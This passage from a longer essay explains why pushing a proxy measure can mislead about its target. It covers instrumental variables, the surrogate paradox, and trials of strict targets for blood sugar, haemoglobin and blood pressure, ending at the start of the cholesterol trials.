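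Research on body weight raises the same problem. In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that whether obesity shortens life has no definite answer until someone specifies how weight is to change. Exercise and dieting could produce the same body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and still affect survival differently. An observational study of weight and death combines all the ways people reach a given weight, in unknown proportions. Hernán and Taubman therefore preferred to ask about the effects of specified actions, such as an exercise programme.

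Pearl replied in 2018 that obesity has consequences whether or not anyone can set it directly. In his view, do(obesity) describes how the body responds to its weight, and a useful model can include this effect even though no health programme changes only weight. An estimate of the effect could help predict what cutting back on soft drinks would do, as long as the model also includes the drinks' other effects on health.

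The disagreement is partly about what body mass index measures. If a given index has the same effect on survival however a person reached it, then the extra benefit of exercise comes through something other than the index, and Pearl's question has an answer. If the effect depends on whether the weight is fat or muscle and where the fat is, then the index, like total cholesterol, combines things that have different effects. Two programmes that lower weight equally but affect survival differently fit either description. Hernán and Taubman's approach is safer for choosing between the two programmes, because it doesn't require deciding which description is correct. Pearl's is more useful for predicting the effect of a third programme, if the assumptions about weight hold.

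### Two equations and three unknowns

Suppose the ambiguity is out of the way, and P acts on V at a constant rate β. A push may also change V by an amount γ through a side route, so that

ΔV = βΔP + γ.

Two pushes, A and B, give

ΔV_A = βΔP_A + γ_A

ΔV_B = βΔP_B + γ_B.

The changes in P and V are measurable, but β, γ_A and γ_B are unknown, so the two pushes give two equations with three unknowns. More pushes do not help by themselves, because each adds one equation and one new unknown γ.

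For example, suppose push A moves P from 10 to 12 and V from 50 to 54. Push B then moves P from 12 to 14 and V from 54 to 51. The effect ratios are +2 and −1.5, and the equations become 4 = 2β + γ_A and −3 = 2β + γ_B. The following solutions fit equally well:

| Effect of P per unit, β | Side route of A, γ_A | Side route of B, γ_B |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | −7 |
| 0 | +4 | −3 |
| −1.5 | +7 | 0 |

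The two pushes don't show whether P helps the target, harms it or has no effect. But subtracting one equation from the other gives γ_A − γ_B = 7 whatever β is, so if the rate is constant, at least one push must have a side route.

Economists and epidemiologists can conclude more by assuming that some γ is zero. An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that changes P, is unrelated to hidden causes of V, and affects V only through P. If the rate is constant, an instrument's effect ratio equals β. Randomly assigning a push makes it unrelated to hidden causes of V, but the push may still affect V by a side route. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) note in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* that a randomised treatment is an instrument for the effect of a blood test or similar measure on the patient's outcome if the treatment affects the outcome only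 through that measure.

With one instrument for one proxy, the data cannot test whether the instrument affects the target only through the proxy. If there is a second instrument, both should give the same β, and the overidentification test checks whether their estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose an experiment with many randomised units gives independent estimates of 2 and −1.5, each with a standard error of 0.5. The gap of 3.5 has a standard error of about 0.71. The test statistic is the square of 3.5/0.71, or about 24.5, far above the usual cut-off of 3.84.

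The analyst must then reject the combined claim that both pushes are valid instruments and that P has the same constant effect in both. The test doesn't show which part is false. A, B or both may have a side route. Both pushes may instead be valid while P's effect changes between 10 and 14. The pushes may also have moved P in different people, some of whom respond better than others. An instrument reveals P's average effect among the people whose P it changes. Economists call this a local average effect, and it can differ between two valid instruments.

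Passing the test doesn't prove that P causes V either. If P has no effect on V, but A and B each add 2 to P and separately add 4 to V, both estimates of β are 2 even though the true value is 0. The test can also miss a real difference in a small study. With standard errors of 2 instead of 0.5, the same gap between +2 and −1.5 would give a statistic of about 1.5, well below the cut-off.

### Three further tests for the worked case

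Three explanations fit the fall in V from 54 to 51 in the worked case, and new pushes can distinguish between them, which further analysis of the old pushes cannot do. The response may be curved, with V at 50, 54 and 51 when P is 10, 12 and 14. There may be a side route, so that P adds 2 to V per unit throughout, but B does 7 units of harm by another path. Or the system may have adapted, so that any push would have worked the first time, but the response reversed because the system had changed after A.

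Three tests could help to separate them. Somebody could apply B alone to a fresh unit, such as a similar school or patient that has had no earlier push, and move P from 10 to 12. Somebody could repeat A on a unit that has already gone from 10 to 12 under A, taking it to 14. Or somebody could use A to take a fresh unit from 10 to 14 at once. The predicted final values of V are:

| Test | Curved response | Side route in B | Adapted system |
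|---|---|---|---|
| B alone, P from 10 to 12, fresh unit | 54 | 47 | 54 |
| A again, P from 12 to 14 | 51 | 58 | 51 |
| A at once, P from 10 to 14, fresh unit | 51 | 58 | 58 |

Applying B alone or repeating A distinguishes the side route from the other two explanations, and the large push with A distinguishes the curve. No single test separates all three, but the large push and either of the other tests are enough if one of these three simple explanations is true.

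The predictions for an adapted system assume that a fresh unit responds to the large push before it adapts. If people learn quickly, V might end up closer to 51, and the result would look like a curved response. Returning P to 10 would then help distinguish the two, because V should go back to 50 if the response is curved but may not if the system has adapted.

Real causes can also combine. The response dropped by 7 points, from +4 under A to −3 under B. Suppose B alone, on a fresh unit, raised V by 0.5. If the effects are additive, 3.5 of the 7 points would come from the change of method, and the other 3.5 from the higher level of P or from adaptation.

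One unit per test would rarely be enough. If the change in V varies between units with a standard deviation of 10, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 between two groups requires about 32 units in each. The units also need to be randomly assigned to the groups.

Even perfect results would leave Taleuntum's question partly open. Suppose the tests give 47, 58 and 58, as expected under the side route. The same numbers would appear if P had no effect on V, with A adding 2 to V per unit of P by its own side route and B subtracting 1.5 per unit by another. The tests would therefore show that the method matters, but not that P contributes to A's effect on V.

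Testing whether the proxy P causes the target V requires an action that changes only P, or a way to apply A while holding P still. If A raises V only through P, V should stay at 50 when P is held at 10. If A raises V only by other routes, V should still rise to 54. With the sick child, one could give the antibiotic and keep the thermometer in warm water, so that the reading stays high while the child recovers. In most real cases, holding P still requires a second action, which may also affect V by other routes.

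Philosophers face the same choice, whether to hold intermediate factors fixed, when they define a cause. Hitchcock (2010), in *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation*, reports Dupré's complaint that Cartwright and Eells hold other causes of the effect fixed but let intermediate factors vary. Dupré would average over both. Holding both fixed leads to accounts of causation along particular paths. For pushes, letting P vary gives the overall effect of A, and holding P fixed gives the part of that effect that does not depend on P.

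### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers face this problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, a proxy such as a blood test that stands in for an outcome patients care about. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can make the outcome worse even when it improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome. They called this the surrogate paradox.

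Their example, which Yin and colleagues reproduce, uses invented numbers for drugs that treat irregular heartbeat. The drugs work only through the surrogate, but an unrecorded trait divides the patients into two groups.

| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Good surrogate without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Good surrogate with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Good outcome if the surrogate is bad | 0% | 98% |
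| Good outcome if the surrogate is good | 98% | 99% |

Across all patients, the drug raises the share with a good surrogate by 62.2 percentage points. Moving everyone from a bad surrogate to a good one would raise the share with a good outcome by 30.1 points. Multiplying the two effects gives a predicted gain of almost 19 points in good outcomes from the drug, which would be correct if the hidden trait did not exist. Instead, the share with a good outcome falls by 4.9 points, from 97.4% to 92.5%, because the drug improves the surrogate in the larger group, where it hardly affects the outcome, and worsens it in the smaller group, where the outcome depends almost entirely on it.

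A good surrogate raises the chance of a good outcome in both groups, so it is a positive cause of the outcome even by Eells's strict standard. The drug's effect on the surrogate differs between the groups. A second drug that acted only on the larger group could raise the surrogate by the same average amount, and the share with a good outcome would then rise by about 0.6 points. The effects of these two pushes would diverge even if neither drug affected the outcome except through the surrogate, nobody adapted, and everyone's response was linear.

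*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a proxy can correlate perfectly with the target within each group of a trial and still mislead about the treatment's effect on the target. Suppose the target equals the proxy for everyone in the comparison group and half the proxy for everyone treated. If treatment raises the average proxy from 10 to 14, the average target falls from 10 to 7. The paper explains how such a change could arise with adenomas, growths in the bowel, some of which can turn into cancer. If a drug cut the share of people with adenomas from 40% to 30%, but the proportion of those people whose adenomas were dangerous rose from 10% to 20%, the share of all people with dangerous adenomas would rise from 4% to 6%. Having adenomas is a proxy made of several components, as in the example with x and y.

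VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, described what has to go wrong for the paradox to occur when surrogate and outcome are positively correlated. At least one of these conditions must hold:

- the treatment has a side route to the outcome that works against its effect through the surrogate;
- something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, so that their correlation misrepresents the surrogate's effect;
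- the people whose surrogate the treatment improves are not the people who benefit from a better surrogate.

The paradox cannot occur if all three conditions are ruled out. The heart-drug example has no side route, but it meets the other two conditions because the hidden trait affects both the surrogate and the outcome and also determines who benefits. The third condition also covers a curved response, because beyond the curve's peak a better surrogate value is bad for the patient.

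Side routes can also make a useful treatment look harmful. In a simulation in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* (2026), a treatment raises the surrogate by 0.3, each unit of the surrogate lowers the outcome by 0.3, and a side route adds 0.5 to the outcome. The true effect is 0.5 − 0.09 = +0.41. An estimate based on the surrogate alone leaves out the side route and gives −0.09.

All these effects are averages, which can hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs an example in which treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody. Treatment raises the share of people with a good outcome by 3 percentage points, but it changes the outcome from bad to good for 26.5% of people and from good to bad for 23.5%. A trial could easily miss this harm, because treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value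 have good outcomes equally often, 50% of the time when the surrogate is bad and 75% when it is good.

### Checking for the paradox in advance

VanderWeele's conditions are hard to check because they refer to hidden traits and to how individuals would have responded. Other researchers have looked for conditions that trial data can test, and *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three that together rule out the paradox. Within each group, people with a higher surrogate must tend to have better outcomes. The treatment must not shift any part of the surrogate's distribution downwards. Treated people must also do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value.

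The heart-drug example passes all but the last of these checks. Among patients whose surrogate is bad, 97% have a good outcome without the drug and about 10% with it. The drug seems to harm them directly, but the example contains no side route. The drug gives almost everyone in the larger group a good surrogate, so the patients who still have a bad one come mostly from the smaller group, where a bad surrogate means a bad outcome. The failed check is therefore a correct warning, but it would mislead someone who used it to find the mechanism.

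Yin and colleagues took another approach for surrogates and outcomes that each have only two values. They assume that investigators know the surrogate's average effect on the outcome from earlier work, and have outcomes under the old treatment but only the surrogate under the new one. When the treatment has no side route, the surrogate's effect must be large enough, not just positive, to rule out the paradox. In the heart-drug example, the threshold is 37.2 percentage points and the surrogate's effect is only 30.1, so the criterion correctly leaves the paradox possible. The data are consistent with a loss of up to about 7 points. The criterion is almost necessary, in the sense that whenever it fails, some process with the paradox could have produced the same data.

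A second push makes any such check less reliable. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) considers an earlier study A, with data on both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new study B, with data on only the surrogate. Conditions that rule out the paradox can be tested only in study A. The results apply to study B only if the surrogate and outcome are related in the same way there, which Hsiao and colleagues think is unlikely. They add that the usual conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed test does not show that the paradox is present.

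An alternative is to ask how different study B would have to be from study A for the treatment to do harm. Researchers start with two curves from study A that relate the average outcome to the surrogate, one for treated people and one for untreated people. They generate many altered versions of these curves within a chosen distance of the originals, then combine each version with the surrogate values from study B to calculate a possible treatment effect. The resilience probability is the share of these effects that are negative, so a high value is a warning, despite the name. If 30 of 1,000 altered versions gave a negative effect, the resilience probability would be 3%.

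Suppose that in study A the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of the surrogate, and the treated and untreated curves coincide. In study B, the treatment raises the surrogate by 2, so the predicted gain is 2. If the slope stays the same, the treatment would do harm only if the treated curve lay more than 2 below the untreated one. Whether a shift of that size is plausible is a medical question. The resilience probability depends on which altered curves the analyst allows and how likely each one is, so it measures sensitivity to stated assumptions more than it measures the actual chance of harm. Hsiao and colleagues say the difficulty lies in deciding how to generate the curves.

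Several earlier studies give the analyst more information, because they show how much the relation has varied. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) uses a set of earlier studies to estimate the probability of the paradox in a new one, and its simulations use ten studies of 100 people each. This helps if the new push resembles the old ones, but ten studies of one class of drug may be a poor guide to a drug that works in another way. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) instead requires a prediction based on the surrogate to remain positively aligned with individual treatment effects across a specified set of possible conditions. The protection extends only to those conditions. If investigators measure the outcome in the new study, they can estimate the treatment's effect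 on it directly and no longer need the surrogate to predict the sign of that effect.

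## Medical trials that pushed one measure further

Medicine has the best-documented cases of pushing a proxy further, because doctors have set stricter and stricter targets for several measurements and tested many of those targets in randomised trials. Strict targets for blood sugar and haemoglobin did harm that had not appeared with milder treatment, while stricter targets for blood pressure have so far continued to help patients.

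### Blood sugar

Doctors track average blood sugar over the previous two to three months with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells) that has glucose attached to it. In type 2 diabetes, blood sugar is too high, and over the years the excess damages small blood vessels in the eyes and kidneys and larger ones in the heart and brain. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier observational studies in which an HbA1c one percentage point higher was associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12 to 14% more deaths.

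The United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS) tested the moderate reduction in blood glucose. Between 1977 and 1991, it enrolled 5,102 people aged 25 to 65 with newly diagnosed diabetes (Holman, Paul and colleagues, 2008, *10-Year Follow-up of Intensive Glucose Control in Type 2 Diabetes*). It excluded people with current angina, heart failure or a heart attack in the past year. In the main comparison, 1,138 patients relied primarily on diet, and 2,729 received insulin or a sulfonylurea, a tablet that makes the pancreas release more insulin.

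After ten years, median HbA1c was 7.9% with diet and 7.0% with drugs. The drug group's risk of any diabetes-related complication or death was 12% lower (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%), according to *2023 UPDATE* (2023), a Portuguese and Brazilian treatment guideline. Most of the gain came from fewer complications in small blood vessels. The risk of a heart attack was 16% lower, just short of statistical significance, and the risk of death was 6% lower (interval from 20% lower to 10% higher).

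After the trial closed in 1997, the patients returned to ordinary care, and the gap in HbA1c disappeared within a year, but the gap in outcomes persisted. Ten years later, Holman and colleagues found a 15% lower risk of heart attack and a 13% lower risk of death in the former drug group. *Forty-four Years of the UK Prospective Diabetes Study* describes a third phase, in which researchers used health service records up to 2021 and found that the risk of death was still about 10% lower. So the first push did improve survival, but the improvement took longer to appear than most trials last. The lasting gap in outcomes also rules out the simplest curved response, under which the outcomes would have converged once HbA1c did.

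In the Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) trial, investigators tried to lower HbA1c further. At 77 centres in the United States and Canada, they randomly assigned 10,251 people with a median HbA1c of 8.1% to a strict target below 6.0% or a standard target of 7.0 to 7.9%. Within a year, the median settled at 6.4% in the strict group and 7.5% in the standard group. In February 2008, 17 months ahead of schedule, they stopped the strict treatment because too many patients were dying. Gerstein and colleagues counted 257 deaths in the strict group and 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). That is one extra death for every 95 patients treated for three and a half years.

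Observational studies had linked lower HbA1c to fewer deaths and cardiovascular events. If those links were causal, lowering HbA1c by 1.1 points should have cut deaths by about 13% and cardiovascular events by about 17%. In the trial, deaths rose. The combined count of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths fell by 10%, with an interval from 22% lower to 4% higher, which is compatible with the forecast.

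Within the combined count, non-fatal heart attacks became less frequent under the strict target (hazard ratio 0.76), while deaths from cardiovascular causes became more frequent (1.35). Judged by non-fatal heart attacks alone, the further push would have looked like a success. The final results, after five years of follow-up, showed the same split between non-fatal heart attacks and deaths.

For deaths, dividing ACCORD's hazard ratio of 1.22 by UKPDS's risk ratio of 0.94 gives 1.30, with an approximate interval from 1.02 to 1.66. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two trials, but it remains a realistic possibility.

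*Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* (Ferreira, 2009) compares ACCORD with two other trials of strict blood sugar control. ADVANCE, an international trial with 11,140 patients, lowered HbA1c to about 6.5%, against 7.3% under standard treatment. The stricter treatment cut kidney disease by 21% but had no significant effect on heart attacks and strokes. The hazard ratio for death was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.06). ADVANCE reached nearly the same HbA1c level as ACCORD without the extra deaths.

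The Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT) started with 1,791 American veterans whose HbA1c averaged 9.4%. Strict treatment lowered the average to 6.9%, compared with 8.4% in the comparison group, but had no significant effect on cardiovascular events. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* reports that small-vessel disease decreased and that deaths rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. VADT is a weak check on ACCORD because it covered roughly the same HbA1c range as the earlier UKPDS. Its results resemble those of UKPDS at the end of the original trial.

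| Trial | HbA1c, milder and stricter treatment | What improved | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKPDS | 7.9% and 7.0% | Small-vessel disease | No clear change at first, 13% lower risk ten years later |
| ACCORD | 7.5% and 6.4% | Non-fatal heart attacks | 22% higher risk |
| ADVANCE | 7.3% and 6.5% | Kidney disease | No clear change |
| VADT | 8.4% and 6.9% | Small-vessel disease | No clear change |

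### Haemoglobin in kidney disease

Kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Failing kidneys make too little of it, so many patients become anaemic. Patients with less haemoglobin also have more heart disease. Manufactured versions of the hormone, such as epoetin, can raise haemoglobin to almost any level a doctor chooses.

An early trial tested a moderate push and a further push in the same population at the same time, so the two could be compared directly. In 1990, the Canadian Erythropoietin Study Group reported on 118 dialysis patients randomly assigned to a placebo or to erythropoietin, with a haemoglobin target of either 9.5 to 11.0 or 11.5 to 13.0 grams per decilitre. After six months, average haemoglobin in the three groups was about 7.4, 10.2 and 11.7. Patients on erythropoietin reported less fatigue and fewer physical symptoms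 than those on the placebo, but quality of life did not clearly differ between the two treated groups.

The first 2.8 grams therefore brought a noticeable gain, but the investigators detected none from the next 1.5 grams. With about 40 patients in each group, they could easily have missed a small one. The trial was also too small and too short to show how either increase affected survival. One warning sign was that the blood vessel access used for dialysis clotted in 11 of the 78 patients on the hormone, compared with 1 of the 40 on the placebo.

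Later trials enrolled enough patients to compare deaths between groups. The Normal Hematocrit trial, published in 1998, enrolled 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease. The investigators aimed for a haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) of 42% in one group and 30% in the other, or about 14 and 10 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre. They stopped the trial early, with 183 deaths in the higher-target group and 150 in the lower. The risk ratio for death or a first non-fatal heart attack was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9, so harm was likely but not established. The *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* summarises the trial as showing no reduction in risk but a better quality of life.

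CHOIR (2006) tested the same idea in patients who did not yet need dialysis. *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that the investigators assigned 715 patients to a target of 13.5 grams and 717 to 11.3, and followed them for a median of 16 months. Death, heart attack, stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure occurred in 125 patients at the higher target and 97 at the lower, a hazard ratio of 1.34 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). 2 Minute Medicine, a news service for doctors, notes criticisms of the trial, including that many patients withdrew and that it was not double-blind. In CREATE, a trial from the same year, a higher target of about 13 grams didn't reduce cardiovascular events, and more patients needed dialysis, according to *Erythropoietin Action in Stress Response, Tissue Maintenance and Metabolism*.

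TREAT (2009), a double-blind trial, was the largest, with 4,038 patients who had diabetes and kidney disease. One group received a long-acting form of the hormone to raise their haemoglobin to 13 grams, and the other received a placebo unless their haemoglobin fell below 9. The median levels were 12.5 and 10.6. The two groups had about the same overall rates of death and cardiovascular events, but 101 patients in the hormone group had strokes, compared with 53 in the placebo group. Patients in the hormone group needed fewer blood transfusions and reported slightly less fatigue.

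The benefits and harms in these trials mostly involve different outcomes. Moderate treatment made patients feel better, and the further push sometimes did too, while the increase in strokes and heart disease appeared at high targets. None of the trials showed that raising haemoglobin from 7 to 10 prolongs life, so we can't say that survival improved with the first push and worsened with the second. Quality of life comes closer to that pattern in the Canadian trial, where only the first push produced a clear gain, but the Normal Hematocrit trial found better quality of life at the higher target. According to the Renal Association's guideline, such gains diminish over time. The guideline's audit measures include the share of patients on the hormone whose haemoglobin is above 12.

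### Blood pressure

Systolic pressure, the higher figure in a blood pressure reading, is the pressure when the heart contracts, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Early trials lowered it moderately. *Pillars of Blood Pressure Management in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* summarises a part of UKPDS in which aiming for a pressure below 150 mmHg reduced heart failure and small-vessel disease. For years, the usual target was 140 mmHg.

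*Effect of Intensive Blood Pressure Lowering* reports that the SPRINT trial randomly assigned 9,361 people aged 50 or over, with high cardiovascular risk but no diabetes, to a systolic blood pressure target below 140 or below 120 mm Hg. After a year, average systolic pressure was about 136 in the first group and 121 in the second. ACCORD's investigators had stopped their trial early, and SPRINT's did the same in 2015, but because the stricter target produced better results. With that target, the hazard ratio was 0.75 for major cardiovascular events and 0.73 for death, and both confidence intervals were entirely below 1.

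It remained unclear whether lowering blood pressure further helped people with diabetes. ACCORD had included a blood pressure trial with 4,733 of its patients, in which systolic pressure averaged 119.3 mm Hg under intensive treatment and 133.5 mm Hg under standard treatment. Intensive treatment did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events, but the hazard ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.06, so the trial had not ruled out a benefit.

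BPROAD, a 2024 trial, then tested the same two targets in 12,821 people with type 2 diabetes, according to *Risk management of cardiovascular disease in older patients with diabetes*. *New pharmacological agents and novel cardiovascular pharmacotherapy strategies in 2024* reports 1.65 major cardiovascular events per 100 patients a year under the strict target and 2.09 under the standard one, a hazard ratio of 0.79.

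Pooled data from earlier trials can be used to check whether this push worked as well as previous ones. In *Call to action*, the British and Irish Hypertension Society cites an estimate of 10% fewer major cardiovascular events for each 5 mmHg reduction, down to at least 120 mmHg in people under 75. The BPROAD groups differed by 11.6 mmHg after a year, which implies a hazard ratio of 0.78, almost exactly the observed ratio. In ESPRIT, another trial from 2024, the difference was 15.7 mmHg, which implies a ratio of 0.72, but the observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.99. The further push helped in both trials, but in ESPRIT it helped less than the earlier estimate implied.

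*Systolic blood pressure targets below 120 mm Hg* combines five trials with 39,434 participants. The strict target reduced deaths from all causes, cardiovascular deaths and major cardiovascular events. It also increased serious adverse events, including fainting and irregular heartbeat. As with haemoglobin, the benefits and harms affect different outcomes, but here the benefits include better survival.

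Blood pressure guidelines have moved towards stricter targets at different speeds. In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology recommended a systolic pressure of 120 to 129 mmHg for patients who tolerate it. *The “Lower Is Better” Debate in Hypertension Management* compares this with the 2025 American guideline, which endorses a target below 130 for everyone. The European guideline cites ACCORD's blood pressure trial as a reason for caution in diabetes, while the American one also mentions a target below 120 for people with diabetes.

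Lowering blood pressure must become harmful at some point, since nobody survives without any. Most patients under the strict targets stayed close to 120, and the trials don't show what a target of 100 would do, so a third push could still harm patients.

### Whether the low level did the harm

The investigators in these trials assigned targets, and doctors did whatever was necessary to reach them. A stricter target usually requires higher doses, because the patient's first treatment has already done what it can at the old dose. When higher doses fail or cause side effects, the doctor adds other drugs. Pushing the measure further therefore partly means changing the treatment, so the trials alone don't show that an HbA1c of 6.4% is itself too low for people with long-standing diabetes, or that a haemoglobin level of 13 grams per decilitre is itself too high for people with kidney disease.

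In ACCORD, patients under the strict target took more drugs of every class. Their doctors changed the drugs or doses 4.4 times a year on average, compared with 2.0 times in the standard group. After three years, these patients had gained 3.5 kilograms, compared with 0.4 in the standard group. Each year, 3.1% of them had an episode of low blood sugar that needed medical help, compared with 1.0% in the standard group.

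Gerstein and colleagues found no explanation for the deaths in their first analyses of severe low blood sugar, individual drugs and weight. They judged low blood sugar the probable cause of only one death in each group. They also warned that such analyses were unlikely to identify or rule out a cause, because doctors had adjusted each patient's treatment based on the patient's response.

Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, examined whether low HbA1c itself explained the deaths. Within the strict group, an average HbA1c one percentage point higher went with a 66% higher risk of death, and the risk rose steadily from 6% to 9%. If low HbA1c had been killing people, the patients with the lowest averages should have died most often. The strict group appeared to do worse than the standard group only where average HbA1c was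 above 7%. Patients whose HbA1c hardly fell in the first year also seemed to be at greater risk, which counts against the theory that a rapid fall was the danger.

This makes it less likely that the low level was the cause, but only the target was assigned at random. Whether a patient reached it depended on the severity of the disease, other illnesses and how reliably the patient took the drugs, all of which can affect survival. An example with invented death rates shows the problem. Suppose 60% of patients would get below 7% under a strict target.

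| | Strict target | Standard target, version A | Standard target, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would get below 7% (60% of patients) | 3% die | 3% die | 1.3% die |
| Would stay above 7% (40% of patients) | 8% die | 5.5% die | 8% die |
| All patients | 5% die | 4% die | 4% die |

In version A, the strict target harms only the patients who stay above 7%. In version B, it harms only those who get below 7%, and the others would have died at a high rate under either target. The trial data would look the same in both versions, because nobody tried to get the standard group below 7%, so we can't identify which of those patients would have stayed above it under the strict target. Riddle and colleagues adjusted for many recorded traits, which reduces this uncertainty, but unrecorded traits can still leave it unresolved. They called for caution, partly because they had not planned the analysis before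 treatment began.

A comparison based on something measured before treatment is safer. The haemoglobin glycation index is how far a patient's HbA1c is above or below the value predicted from their blood glucose. HealthDay, a medical news service, reports an analysis that divided ACCORD's patients into three groups by this index. The strict target raised deaths only in the high-index group (hazard ratio 1.41, interval 1.10 to 1.80). In the other two groups, it reduced cardiovascular events by about a quarter.

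Patients within each of these groups received the strict target at random, so this comparison avoids the problem in the table. But investigators chose this way of dividing the patients after the trial, from many possible ways. If the finding is correct, HbA1c behaves partly like the proxy with two components, x and y, because it reflects both blood sugar and how readily glucose attaches to a patient's haemoglobin. A doctor who sees a high HbA1c caused by ready attachment may prescribe more drugs than the patient's blood sugar requires. The patient's blood sugar could then become too low while HbA1c still looked too high. This would also be consistent with the deaths that Riddle and colleagues found at higher HbA1c, though nobody has shown that it explains them.

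The higher haemoglobin target in the CHOIR trial required about double the dose of epoetin. Szczech and colleagues re-examined the trial in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes* (2008). At four months, more patients in the higher-target group had missed their target and were on high doses. Missing the target and taking a high dose were each associated with more deaths and cardiovascular events. Szczech and colleagues detected no extra risk from the higher target among patients who reached their assigned target.

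This suggests that the drug did harm by a side route, which the clotting in the Canadian trial makes plausible. But doctors raised the dose when haemoglobin failed to rise, and a poor response is often a sign of inflammation or other illness. The sickest patients would therefore have received the most epoetin even if it had been harmless. To tell whether the drug or the illness did the harm, investigators would have to assign the dose itself at random, as in the tests that distinguish a curved response from a side route.

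A comparison of ACCORD and ADVANCE also suggests that the level of HbA1c was not decisive. The two trials reached nearly the same HbA1c, but the hazard ratio for death was 1.31 times as high in ACCORD as in ADVANCE, with an approximate interval from 1.05 to 1.64. According to Ferreira, more than 90% of patients under ACCORD's strict target took a glitazone, a drug that makes the body more sensitive to insulin, compared with fewer than 20% in ADVANCE. HbA1c fell by 1.4 points in four months in ACCORD and by only 0.5 points in six months in ADVANCE.

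In the other UKPDS comparison, 342 overweight patients received metformin, a drug that mainly reduces the liver's output of glucose. Their median HbA1c was 7.4%, against 8.0% with conventional treatment, a smaller gap than with insulin or sulfonylureas. Even so, their risk of death during the trial was 36% lower. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were so few patients, but it is hard to explain by HbA1c alone.

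Some researchers dispute even the direction of ACCORD's result. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a 2023 reanalysis of the trial, makes the opposite claim in its title after adjusting for patients who switched treatment. The adjustment depends on a model of how switching affected survival. Comparing the groups as randomized doesn't require such a model, so it remains the better guide to what happens when doctors adopt the strict target.

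### Different patients in the early and late trials

UKPDS and ACCORD lowered blood sugar in different kinds of patients. UKPDS patients had newly diagnosed diabetes, and the trial excluded many people with heart disease. ACCORD's patients had lived with diabetes for a median of ten years, and 35% had already had a cardiovascular event. Their arteries may have been too damaged for lower blood sugar to protect them, and they may have been less able to withstand an episode of low blood sugar. If so, even a moderate reduction in blood sugar might have failed to help ACCORD's patients, and a larger reduction might have helped UKPDS patients.

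In ACCORD, patients who had no earlier cardiovascular event, or who started with an HbA1c of 8.0% or less, seemed to have fewer cardiovascular events under the strict target. But Gerstein and colleagues ran 15 statistical tests of subgroups and secondary outcomes, and calculated a 54% chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The increase in deaths showed no sign of differing between subgroups, which weakens the idea that it was confined to the sickest patients. That finding doesn't extend to people as early in their disease as those in UKPDS, though.

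Standard care also changed between the two diabetes trials. UKPDS enrolled its last patient in 1991, ten years before ACCORD enrolled its first, and by the time ACCORD began, many patients were taking drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure. These drugs prevent some of the heart attacks that lower blood sugar might have prevented, so there was less to gain from lowering it further. The haemoglobin trials are also hard to compare, because their patients ranged from people on dialysis with heart disease to people whose kidneys still worked well enough that they didn't need dialysis.

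Investigators could avoid these differences by assigning similar patients to three targets at the same time, as the Canadian group did in 1990, but they would need many more patients. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 4% and 5% would require about 6,700 patients in each group, or 20,000 in all.

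## Medical trials that pushed one measure by different means

Doctors have pushed cholesterol for longer and in more ways than any other proxy. Since the 1960s, investigators have lowered it with diet, bowel surgery and several kinds of drug, and have counted heart attacks and deaths in most of the large trials. The trials of strict targets for blood sugar and haemoglobin left it unclear whether the harm came from low blood sugar and high haemoglobin themselves or from the extra treatment. With cholesterol, we can compare treatments that produced similar changes by different means.

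Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries most of it and can lodge in artery walls. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries some of it back to the liver. Heart disease is more common in people with more LDL cholesterol and less common in people with more HDL cholesterol. The earliest trials targeted total cholesterol, which combines the two kinds, as in Spirtes and Scheines's hypothetical population.

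### Clofibrate, then statins

When the World Health Organization's clofibrate trial began in 1965, doctors knew that high cholesterol was associated with heart disease but not whether it caused the disease. *A co-operative trial in the primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1978) reports that investigators in Edinburgh, Budapest and Prague recruited 15,745 healthy men aged 30 to 59. They randomly assigned men in the top third for cholesterol to clofibrate (5,331 men) or olive oil capsules (5,296 men). Another 5,118 men from the bottom third also took olive oil, to show how men with naturally low cholesterol fared.

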